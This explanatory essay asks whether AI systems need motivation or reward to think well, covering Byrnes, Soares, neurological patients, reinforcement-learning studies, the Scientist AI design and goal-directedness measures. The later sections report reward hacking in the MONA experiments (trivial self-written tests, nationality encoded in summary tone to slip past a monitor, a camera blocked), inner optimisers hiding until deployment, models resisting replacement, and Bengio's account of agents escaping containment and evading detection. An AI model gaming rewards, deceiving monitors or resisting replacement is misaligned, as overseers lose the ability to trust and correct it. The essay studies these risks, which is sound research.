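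The same problem arises in a machine that has no arm, because a habit of thought, as Byrnes pointed out, has the same form: "when I face this kind of problem, I will think this kind of thought". Suppose a student can try an integral by expanding the brackets or by looking for a substitution, and she does whichever she expects to do. Expanding solves 5 such problems in 100, and substitution solves 40. Her predictions about her own next move come true under either habit, so prediction error alone will never push her towards the better one. Reward would, because substitution works eight times as often.

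Byrnes accepted that a system without reward could still answer a hard question if the answer "jumps to mind", as he thought it did for GPT-3. But in his view, the system would struggle to learn when to break a problem into parts, when to brainstorm and when to give up on a dead end.

In his account of the brain, every thought gets a rating as it appears. *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* calls this rating valence, which is roughly how appealing or off-putting the thought feels. A thought with a good rating stays and brings up others, while one with a bad rating is replaced by something new. People notice this when they think of going to the gym and then to a café instead. Rats may do something similar. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish found that when a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire as if it were running down one path and then the other.

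The ratings also have to spread from ends to means. A robot that values a Mars colony needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant that the robot doesn't have. Unless some of the colony's value passes back along this chain, the robot will rate an idea for making lubricant no higher than an idea about the weather. Byrnes thinks the brain passes value back by memorising which thoughts have led towards things it already values.

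One reply is that, in the student example, a good predictor could learn that substitution works 40 times in 100 and expanding works 5, since these are ordinary facts about integrals. A line of code could then compare the two figures and choose the method with the higher one. So hard thinking needs a selector, but the selector need not be a desire about the world. But thinking involves an enormous number of such choices, including whether to spend time comparing the options, and consulting a predictor before every step would be far too slow. Brains avoid the delay by turning past rewards into habits, and a fast machine would probably need a learned selector too.

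Byrnes had once favoured machines of this kind. In his 2019 post *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, he was especially enthusiastic about systems that answer questions and don't improve themselves, and for a month or two he hoped to build them by prediction alone. He said he lost interest because the design offered weaker safety guarantees than he had thought, because people would want robots and agents anyway (as Gwern also feared), and because he no longer believed such a system could be competent enough to help much with AI safety. In 2022 he added a note to the post warning that it no longer reflected his thinking. But he called himself only "currently skeptical" about thought without reward, and said he didn't want to discourage others from working on it.

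### Borrowed motivation

Language models then became far more capable than one would expect from the 2021 argument, even though most of their training was still prediction. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes attributed this to imitation. When a pretrained model learns that people write a certain word in a certain context, it also becomes disposed to write that word itself, without needing any desire to copy them. A person predicts someone else's speech as a sound and has to want to copy it before doing so.

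Byrnes used a guess about a difficult proof to illustrate how much he thinks imitation contributes. A random network might produce the proof with probability 10^−50. After pretraining the figure might be 0.1 per cent, after training on human or AI feedback 1 per cent, and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers 30 per cent. On these invented numbers, pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times and later training about 8 times, so reward accounts for only 5 per cent of the doublings. Those last 8 doublings still matter a great deal, because a model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts is of little use to a mathematician who can try only once.

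If Byrnes is right, a system can do hard thinking without motivation as long as motivated people have done similar thinking and written it down. Their drafts and textbooks record which approaches they dropped and which they pursued. The system can learn those choices without the boredom or excitement that led people to make them.

Byrnes doesn't expect this to last. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that there are only two ways an AI could, in practice, found companies or invent new sciences: by imitating people, or by searching for actions that will fulfil its desires about the future, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. He thinks imitation will stop working somewhere beyond what people have written.

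In a comment under that post, Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Human beings in a comparable position invented writing, farming and physics, with no outside supply of text. For the models to do as much, some process in the box would have to select which new ideas to keep. If it kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects that errors would build up until the whole system went badly wrong. He thinks the selection would have to depend on whether ideas served some purpose, and that over the centuries its effects would far outweigh whatever the models had learned from people.

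A commenter objected that Byrnes was describing poor imitation. Humans invent things, the commenter argued, so a good enough imitation of humans would too, and it might also copy their social instincts. Even adults who forgot everything after an hour might be able to invent things by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes answered that models imitate what a person knows but not how that knowledge grows. He said a model trained on the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but he doubted that it would learn how to make sense of an unfamiliar subject.

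Byrnes's box requires more than the Scientist AI or cognitive emulation is meant to do. A mathematical community could keep the proofs that pass a mechanical check, and a physics community the theories that predict its measurements, and neither test depends on what anybody wants. But someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving. Both designs leave that decision to people, and there are no people in the box. His argument is therefore much stronger against a civilisation of goalless machines than against a goalless research assistant. For the same reason, a new discovery by a language model wouldn't refute him if people chose the problem and judged the result.

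### Wanting as steering

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion from behaviour, without any theory of the brain. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) responds to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and asked when agent theorists would admit their mistake. Soares observed that those models were also poor at long tasks, such as large new engineering projects, and argued that the two facts were the same fact.

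Soares says a system "wants" an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk that way if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that wanting in this sense needn't involve feelings or human-style desires.

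Long tasks favour such behaviour. If each step of a project succeeds 98 per cent of the time, a system that follows a fixed recipe will finish 50 steps about 36 per cent of the time, and 500 steps about once in 24,000 attempts. If the system can notice each failure and retry up to twice, and the attempts are independent, a step fails for good only 8 times in a million, and the system finishes all 500 steps more than 99 per cent of the time. The improvement comes entirely from checking whether the world is as the plan requires and acting when it isn't.

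Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution produced wanting in this way. *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, compares a thermostat with Sphex wasps, which can handle a wider range of problems. It explains that animals often survived better with strategies that worked against more kinds of obstacles.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some related evidence. The researchers suspected that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on long tasks, and designed simple tests of each. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. This may partly reflect general ability, since models that are better at one thing are usually better at most things. The researchers called the results preliminary. Even if they hold, a system can adapt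 to obstacles in a task without caring about the task once it is over.

Soares admitted that his claim seemed almost a tautology, and by his definition of wanting it nearly is, because a system that overcomes every obstacle to building a bridge counts as wanting to build it. The definition also leaves open which part of the system does the wanting. In the 500-step project, for example, a ten-line scaffold could do all the checking and retrying.

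Critics also replied that the wants might be shallow. A novelist can plant clues by deciding who the murderer is and then adding hints, and neither step seems to need a deep desire. One critic predicted that AIs would handle such tasks without any general drive that persisted across situations. Another suggested that a system might want only whatever its prompt told it to want, like an employee whose manager keeps track of the long-term plan. A defender of Soares agreed that this would be very safe but said it would still count as wanting. But if the argument covers wants that disappear when the job ends, it gives no reason to expect the lasting preferences that would lead a system to resist being switched off.

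The argument also applies better to acting than to thinking. Someone building a bridge meets obstacles in the world, such as a late delivery or a flood. The obstacles to proving a theorem are mostly in the problem itself, and a mathematician overcomes them by having a better idea. The two kinds of obstacle overlap when more resources would help the thinker. A theorem prover that tried to overcome every obstacle, including a shortage of computing time, would have a reason to obtain more computers, but one that only chose which lemmas to try would not.

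### Patients who do not start, and patients who do not stop

Brain damage can take away part of a person's motivation and leave most of their intellect intact. *Auto-activation deficit* (2001), by the neurologists Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois, describes the clearest cases. The condition follows damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, for example from carbon monoxide poisoning. Patients may sit for hours doing nothing, without being paralysed or sad, and many report that their minds are blank. One man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower and began to move as soon as his son told him to. Patients can reason and remember well when a doctor asks them questions, and the first ones Laplane's team described had normal intellectual abilities.

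In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Liane Schmidt and colleagues asked 13 patients to squeeze a handgrip. When told to use more force, the patients squeezed harder, much as healthy people did. When a harder squeeze would win more money, they failed to match their effort to the sum at stake. Yet their skin responses varied with the sum, a sign that they registered its value. The patients could judge the reward and make the effort, but the reward no longer motivated them to do so.

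This looks much like the division of labour that Connor Leahy described for cognitive emulation, in which volition comes from outside the system that has the ability. It is good evidence that an adult can keep their reasoning skills after losing much of their initiative. But Byrnes's claim is mainly about learning how to think, and these patients don't test it because they had acquired their skills over decades with healthy basal ganglia. The injuries also left much of the reward system intact, so a patient may respond to a doctor's question because they still want, in some weak way, to answer it.

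In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Antonio Damasio described a patient called Elliot, a successful businessman who lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation for a brain tumour. Elliot still scored well on intelligence tests, but he lost his job, his savings and two marriages. At work he could spend an afternoon considering whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He felt little emotion about any of it. In the laboratory he could list many responses to a social problem and predict their consequences, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

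Another of Damasio's patients with similar damage had to choose between two dates for his next appointment. For nearly half an hour he compared other engagements, the likely weather and anything else that might affect the choice. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient said that was fine. He easily found things to consider but had no sense that the question was too minor for half an hour of thought. This is close to what Byrnes predicts for a thinker without reward.

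Damasio's group also tested such patients with a card game. Two decks paid $100 a card, but occasional heavy penalties left players $250 behind for every ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card, with smaller penalties that left players $250 ahead. Healthy players moved to the $50 decks, while patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes kept returning to the $100 decks. In a 1997 study by Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others, three of the six patients could explain which decks were bad and still chose from them.

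Damasio concluded that good decisions depend on emotional signals from the body. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah proposed a simpler explanation. In the original game, the bad decks pay well for the first few cards, so players learn to prefer them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, similar patients did about as well as healthy people. The patients may just have trouble unlearning a preference, which is a narrower problem than reasoning without emotion.

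Damage in infancy gives a better test of learning. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues reported on two adults who had suffered frontal injuries before the age of 16 months. Both had developed ordinary intellectual abilities, which counts against the idea that all thinking depends on the damaged region. But they reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. Patients injured as adults can usually still reason about such questions when asked in a laboratory. The two patients injured in infancy seem never to have learned what Elliot knew but couldn't use. This is only two patients, and most of each one's reward system was intact, but the result suggests that how much motivation matters for learning depends on what is being learned.

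It's also unclear how far this applies to machines. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, warns that people's intuitions about intelligence have been shaped by knowing only intelligence that evolved biologically. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and thought may be tied to reward for that reason alone. The patients show what happens when a system built around reward loses some of it, but an engineer who never included reward might solve the same problems differently.

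### What reward adds to a language model

Researchers can test this more directly in language models by comparing the same network before and after reinforcement learning. The best-known case is *DeepSeek-R1*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek had a pretrained model write several answers to each of many problems, and a program rewarded answers that were correct and in the required format. Training then made answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely, without showing the model how to reason at this stage.

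On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent with one attempt per problem. When it answered each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7 per cent. It also began to write much longer solutions, check its work and switch approaches. Byrnes had argued in 2021 that a machine would need reward to learn these skills.

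Other researchers soon asked whether the model had learned them from reward. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by letting models try each problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the models trained with reinforcement learning did much better than the original models. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models did as well and often better. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts. The original models could already solve nearly every problem that the trained models could.

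Much of this follows from the arithmetic of repeated attempts. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Raising the 1 per cent to 30 makes a huge difference to someone who gets one answer but very little to someone who gets 256. However, a person with 256 answers still has to identify a correct one. Yue and colleagues could do this with an answer key. Without one, repeated attempts only move the work of selection from the model to whoever reads the answers.

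In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du removed the need for an answer key. Their method uses no reward and no further training. It raises the model's probability for each whole solution to a power, such as the fourth, and samples in proportion to the result, which favours solutions that were already likely under the model.

A small example shows how this can avoid dead ends. Suppose a model starts a solution with step X 60 per cent of the time and with step Y 40 per cent. After X it divides its probability equally among six continuations, so each complete solution has probability 0.1. After Y it always continues in the same way, so that solution has probability 0.4. Sharpening only the first step, by raising its probabilities to the fourth power, favours X by about five to one. Sharpening whole solutions gives the six that start with X a total weight of 6 × 0.1^4,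 or 0.0006, against 0.0256 for the one that starts with Y, so the method chooses Y about 98 per cent of the time.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, this sampling method raised accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning on similar problems reached 78.5 per cent. On a programming test that the reinforcement learning hadn't trained for, the sampling method scored 57.3 per cent and reinforcement learning scored 53.7. So most of the gain in mathematics needed no reward, though it did need a selector and a lot of extra computing for each answer. The method also depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to the truth, which it often is on familiar school mathematics but not on a question that everyone has got wrong, where the model finds the popular mistake most likely.

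Constantin Venhoff and colleagues came closest to separating the ability to reason from knowing when to use it in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They found patterns of internal activity that accompany particular reasoning steps, such as checking a result or backtracking, and triggered them in a pretrained model when a model trained to reason would have used them. This closed up to 91 per cent of the performance gap between the two models, although they intervened on only 12 per cent of the text and changed none of the pretrained model's weights.

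*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* cites all three papers to support the claim that language models owe their abilities mainly to imitation. The papers do support it, but Venhoff's result also fits Byrnes's older argument well, because further training taught the models when to use reasoning steps they had already learned in pretraining.

*ProRL* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, found a limit to the sceptical results. After much longer reinforcement learning, a small model solved some problems that the model it started from failed on every attempt. That earlier model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so the study doesn't show what reward could do alone. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post wrote that reinforcement learning was taking up a growing share of training and that papers from 2025 might not stay relevant for long. Byrnes had already written in *Foom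 & Doom 2* that his rule of thumb might fail if developers scaled reinforcement learning up far enough. The percentages above are mostly for small models from one year. They show that a pretrained model can reason much better than its first answer suggests, but not how far imitation and clever sampling can go.

### Rewarding thought for accuracy alone

The designers of the Scientist AI accept that thinking involves choices and that a system must learn to make them well. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses the objection in an appendix on capability without goal-directedness, with tools such as databases, simulations and running code as its examples. A learned component may choose which tool to use, but its training should define success as a lower penalty on the Predictor's own objective, never as an effect in the world. The Predictor can also learn what tools tend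 to return from records of past use.

The paper states this rule for tools, but the Explainer follows a similar one, since its statements are supposed to be judged by whether they make the Predictor's answers more accurate. In the earlier example, two lemmas raised the probability of a conjecture from 0.5 to 0.82. If the records show that the conjecture is true, the penalty under log loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, and training can credit the lemmas with the difference. Two irrelevant lemmas would leave the penalty at 0.69 and get no credit. Over many problems, the Explainer could learn when to split a question and which lines of thought are unproductive.

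This would restore the second of Byrnes's two kinds of competition, with accuracy deciding the winner. The student's habit of looking for substitutions would win because it more often leads to the right answer, and the answer to an integral doesn't depend on what anybody does with it. By contrast, a chatbot that learns from its users' approval can get more approval by changing how they feel.

DeepSeek's training for R1-Zero was already close to this, because it rewarded the model for matching fixed answers and following a format. R1-Zero's success is therefore some evidence that rewarding accuracy can teach a model to manage its own thinking. It is weaker evidence that such a model would have no goals, because a model can also raise its score by fooling the checker, and DeepSeek's model began by imitating people who had goals.

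The reply is least convincing where thinking requires new evidence. Chemists learn which experiments to run partly by running bad ones. Under consequence-invariant training, the Predictor could study chemists' experiments, but only a later version could learn from the Predictor's own. Progress would come in rounds, with people deciding after each one what to add to the training data. That may be fast enough for many purposes, but it is slower than Byrnes's chemist, who learns from each experiment before starting the next.

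An experiment could distinguish between most of these claims. Researchers would first train a small network on finished results, such as theorems, measurements and working programs, with the reasoning removed, because ordinary text is full of people who write "this isn't working" and try something else. They would then make three versions of the network. The first would get no further training, the second would learn to reason while being rewarded only for accuracy on fixed records, and the third would learn from tasks in which its actions had consequences. All three would face new problems with the same limit on computing and no answer key. Some problems would contain a promising approach that fails after twenty steps, so researchers could measure how long each version persisted with it.

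Byrnes's view in its general form predicts that the version without reward would do badly, and the designers of the Scientist AI could agree. They disagree about the other two versions. If the version trained on accuracy kept pursuing dead ends that the third had learned to abandon, hard thinking would seem to require motivation to get results. If the two did equally well, a way of selecting good thoughts would seem to be enough.

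Researchers would also have to check whether the accuracy-trained version had accidentally acquired a stake in the effects of its answers. They could ask it the same question twice, adding the second time that a particular answer would lead to more computing power or to a shutdown, where this consequence had no bearing on the truth. A disinterested system should give the same probability both times. If the accuracy-trained version reasoned well but changed its answer, training for accuracy alone would have produced both the ability and the motive. That would be a much more serious problem for the Scientist AI than poor reasoning.

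## Whether goals appear in a system trained to predict

Rewarding a network only for accuracy removes the most obvious source of goals, a reward for changing the world. But a predictor could still learn goals from the people who wrote its training text, or develop them because its forecasts alter the events they describe or because a search process forms inside the network by accident.

### Characters in the text

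In September 2022, a writer known as janus proposed that models trained only to predict text, such as GPT-3, are simulators. Researchers had spent years debating whether future AIs would be agents, genies that carry out orders, or oracles, and janus thought GPT-3 was none of these. A text predictor might have no goals and still produce characters who do, just as the laws of physics have no goals but govern people who do.

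These characters, like the con man mentioned earlier, appear when a few lines of code repeatedly pick a next word from the predictor's probabilities and add it to the text. Each new word is also evidence about who is supposed to be speaking. Suppose a transcript opens with a financial adviser greeting a client, and 95 per cent of such advisers in the training text are honest while 5 per cent are swindlers. A swindler promises a "guaranteed" return with probability 0.6, and an honest adviser does so with probability 0.02, so the promise turns up about 5 per cent of the time. When it does, the probability that the adviser is a swindler rises from 5 to 61 per cent, because 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.019) ≈ 0.61, and the predictor will mostly continue as a swindler would. The system then behaves as if it wants the client's money, although nothing in the network has changed.

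Critics agreed that language models are predictors but doubted that they work by running a simulation forward in time. The swindler example holds even if the critics are right, because it requires only a model that can guess what sort of person produced a text. Guessing this helps any model predict what comes next.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, examines what could go wrong if people used such a model for difficult research. It warns that the supposed predictor might be a deceptive agent, and that even a faithful prediction of what humans would write might be unsafe. It also argues that whenever users ask for more, they have to condition the model on something less likely, which adds risk.

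An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a user gives the model the title page of a paper from 2040 and lets it write the rest, and the model expects a malign AI to write one in a hundred papers that year. If the title promises a modest result, which 10 per cent of human papers and 20 per cent of the AI's papers achieve, the chance that the AI is the author is about 2 per cent. If the title promises a complete solution to AI safety, which one in 10,000 human papers and one in ten of the AI's papers appear to contain, the chance rises to 91 per cent. The model would then be predicting what a hostile superintelligence would like people to read. Hubinger and colleagues still thought that conditioning a model on a good outcome could do much better than hoping for one, mainly if the model put the chance that such an AI already existed well below 50 per cent.

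Few people now use the kind of model that janus and Hubinger described. Developers train chat models further so that they stay in one helpful character. But pretraining still comes first, and in his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio counts imitation among the likely causes of recent misbehaviour. When a model copies patterns from people's writing, it also picks up their goals. Self-preservation is common in human writing, and Bengio thinks this may partly explain why some models act to preserve themselves when they learn that a newer version will replace them.

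The other part may be instrumental, since a system that stays in operation can do more towards almost any goal. The two explanations predict different behavior in at least one case. Suppose researchers tell a model that its replacement will finish the current task faster and better. A model whose only goal was to finish the task would have no reason to resist. If the model resisted anyway, imitation would be the more likely explanation, although the model might have other goals that its replacement wouldn't share.

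The Scientist AI's designers would deal with imitation by recording most text as communication acts, so the system would treat a plea not to be switched off as evidence about whoever wrote it. Users would also ask the Predictor how likely a particular method is to work, rather than have it write a paper from 2040. The answer shouldn't depend on who might have proposed the method.

But the Predictor would still have learned how the characters talk. The designers argue that it would keep all of a language model's ability to predict text, because anyone could recover the next-word probabilities by querying it about suitably worded statements. For instance, a program could query the probability that the adviser's next word is "guaranteed", repeat this for every other word, pick one and continue, which would generate the swindler's speech again. Labelling the records therefore keeps the goals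 in the text from shaping the Predictor's answers by default, but it doesn't remove them from what the Predictor has learned.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 95 per cent chance if they rush to withdraw their money. They stay calm as long as the published chance of failure is below 30 per cent.

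| Published chance of failure | What depositors do | Resulting chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Leave their money in | 5% |
| 20% | Leave their money in | 5% |
| 40% | Withdraw | 95% |
| 95% | Withdraw | 95% |

Publishing a forecast of 20 or 40 per cent makes it wrong, but forecasts of 5 and 95 per cent are both exactly right once published. Both have an expected log loss of about 0.20, so a forecaster that aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer either and could save the bank or destroy it.

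The tie depends on the numbers. If a run made failure 99 per cent certain, publishing 99 per cent would have an expected loss of only 0.06, compared with 0.20 for publishing 5 per cent, because the outcome would be easier to predict. Training on the results of published forecasts, which the Scientist AI's designers forbid, would therefore push a network towards causing bank runs, and the network could acquire a goal this way.

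Medicine has a more familiar version of the problem. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), on the use of prediction models for treatment decisions, cites work by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues on accurate models that produce harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model gives a group of 100 patients a 10 per cent chance of survival, and their doctors decide to spare them a gruelling treatment with which 40 would have survived. Ten survive, so the model was perfectly calibrated, but 30 more would have lived if they had been treated. The model has no goals, so removing goals from a predictor doesn't make its forecasts harmless.

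The Scientist AI's designers treat the published answer as an intervention, a change made to the world from outside, which they write as do(). This distinguishes imposing a forecast from observing one. If an analyst who has read the bank's accounts publishes a figure of 95 per cent, that is a bad sign about the accounts. A figure picked by rolling dice is no evidence about the accounts, but depositors will still rush to withdraw their money when it is published. The Predictor must learn that do(publish 95%) can change its estimates of what happens next but not of what the bank held last month. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests teaching it this partly with small artificial cases in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts.

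A published value q is consistent if the Predictor would still give the same figure after taking its publication into account:

q = Q(failure | evidence, do(publish q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate. The bank example has two solutions, 5 and 95 per cent, and the Scaffold selects one using a written rule that people can audit.

Sometimes no published forecast can be right, because people react to it. Suppose drivers take the motorway if the published chance of a jam is below 50 per cent, which makes a jam 80 per cent likely, and otherwise stay at home, which makes it 20 per cent likely. The designers would then let the Scaffold publish the figure that comes closest, 50 per cent, which is still 30 points too high.

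This is a good answer for one bank, but it is harder to apply to many forecasts that affect one another. Thirty banks with two consistent values each could have about a billion combinations, too many for a Scaffold to compare. Someone would need a way to search for acceptable combinations, and if the search used a learned component, that component might have preferences of its own. The answer also assumes that the Predictor can predict how people will react to its forecasts. It would have little evidence about this at first, because nobody has yet lived with such a system.

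### A search nobody asked for

In 2019, Hubinger and several colleagues argued that training could produce an optimiser inside a network whose objective differed from the training objective. In a similar way, evolution selected animals for having descendants but produced people who use contraception.

Some predictions require planning. A network that predicts the moves of strong chess players could memorise millions of positions, but it could save a lot of space by searching for good moves instead. People plan, so a very good predictor of people would probably contain some machinery for planning. This machinery is harmless if the network uses it only to work out what somebody else will do, but it becomes dangerous if the network uses it to choose its own answers based on what they will lead to.

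A network that did this might match the training records perfectly and wait, because training would change it if it made a visible error. The training loss would then not reveal the problem. But accuracy training doesn't reward a network for having such a plan, and the extra computation uses capacity that could go to predicting. The designers of the Scientist AI also rely on their argument that coordinated errors are rare. This reply is weaker because a network that predicts people would already have most of the parts it needs for planning, and nobody has measured how large a change would redirect them.

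Researchers have found internal models and planning in real networks. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small GPT trained to predict moves in the board game Othello had formed a representation of the board and used it to make its predictions. Other studies have found that language models sometimes select a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. Some of these abilities arose from training on prediction alone. None of the studies found a network choosing its predictions to achieve a goal.

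In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals and plans inside a language model as it pursued a goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a marked square one step at a time. The model did worse on mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model seemed to be responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout.

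The researchers then trained small networks called probes to read the model's internal activity. The probes could recover a rough map, including the positions of the model and the goal, and a plan several steps long. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, its activity contained more information about the overall layout and the later steps. Afterwards it was more focused on the next move.

One version of the maze contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts without being told to, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A plausible explanation is that keys are nearly always useful in stories and games, so the model had learned to fetch them. If so, this is a small example of a goal acquired through imitation. But the model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which often rewards collecting useful things,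 and Arghal and colleagues didn't test an earlier version of it.

The study doesn't provide an example of the inner optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues feared. The main goal was in the prompt, and a model that follows instructions has to represent the goal it is given. An inner optimiser would have a goal that nobody gave it, so a researcher wouldn't know in advance what to train the probe to find.

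### Measuring how hard a model tries

Comparing stages of training requires a way to measure goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, count a system as goal-directed if its behaviour is close to optimal for many simple reward functions, each of which gives reward in only a few situations. They tested this measure in toy environments. Any measure based on success can understate the goal-directedness of a clumsy system and overstate that of a capable one.

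Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, corrected for ability. They defined goal-directedness as the share of a model's relevant ability that it puts to use:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 centimetres, and the model's skill at measuring, tested separately, should let it reach 17. If its towers average 16.5 centimetres, it has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it should be able to gain over random choices, so its score is 0.75.

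Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, even with five or fewer blocks to handle. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then took only one measurement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, so the score seems to reflect a fairly stable property of each model.

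The team tested models available in early 2025, and newer agents may well be more goal-directed. A bigger limitation here is that they measured only the pursuit of goals given in the prompt. A model with a strong goal of its own might score badly because it was pursuing that goal instead. All the models had also been through reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the scores what pretraining alone would have produced.

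### Before and after reinforcement learning

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers supply the reward. On nine collections of text, the RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting the next word, even on conversations with chat assistants, the kind of text they were supposed to be good at. Further training on each collection didn't close the gap.

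The RLHF models were much better at predicting their own text. They gave the most likely next word an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the pretrained models on theirs. When asked the same question 100 times, the RLHF models repeated the same sentences in the same order, with different wording in between. On average, the most common run of ten words appeared in 60 of the 100 answers. In the examples the researchers mapped, the pretrained model's answers had no such shared outline, as one would expect if it was writing as a different person each time.

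Li and colleagues think the trade-off between acting and predicting may be fundamental. To carry out a long plan, an agent has to limit what it might do later so that it knows roughly what to expect, whereas a predictor has to account for every possibility the evidence leaves open. They suggest that a system meant to do both might combine separate models for each, which is close to the division in the Scientist AI.

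They also found that a simple probe could read a model's next few words from its internal activity more accurately after RLHF, and described this as a kind of thinking ahead. That evidence is weaker, because predictable text is easier for a probe to predict whether or not the model plans ahead. The comparison supports the view that reinforcement learning turns a predictor into something more like an agent, but it measures how the models write and doesn't show that either model had goals.

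In the September post, Bengio says that developers of current models use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that reaches correct answers, actions that complete tasks, and behaviour that human raters, or AI systems that imitate them, approve of. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model keeps acting as if they continued. Bengio uses this to explain incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had ordered. Larger models with more training are better at finding ways to succeed, including bad ones.

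Bengio offers these as hypotheses. They fit the incidents well, but every agent involved had learned from both human text and rewards, so the incidents can't show how much each contributed. Experiments that change only the reward are more informative.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind at Google DeepMind and reported them in *MONA*. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They were particularly concerned with multi-step hacks, in which an early action sets up a later payoff.

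Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows from it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives it credit only for the current step, plus an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later:

Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer has to judge an action without seeing what it led to. The model can still learn to make sensible plans, but only ones that look sensible to the overseer.

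In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, but that the program will earn 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training scores the tests by the total reward, which is 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA scores them only by the first reward, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no incentive to make them easy. In the experiment, ordinary training produced easy tests, high rewards and programs that failed a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

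In the second experiment, the model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it described her margin as extremely low. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

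The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first box went in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, while an agent trained one step at a time did not.

These results support the idea that a model learns to scheme further ahead when its reward depends on later steps. Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version of this in a formal model, where an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, but a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current step and the approval it receives for that step. The MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that stores the expected test answers.

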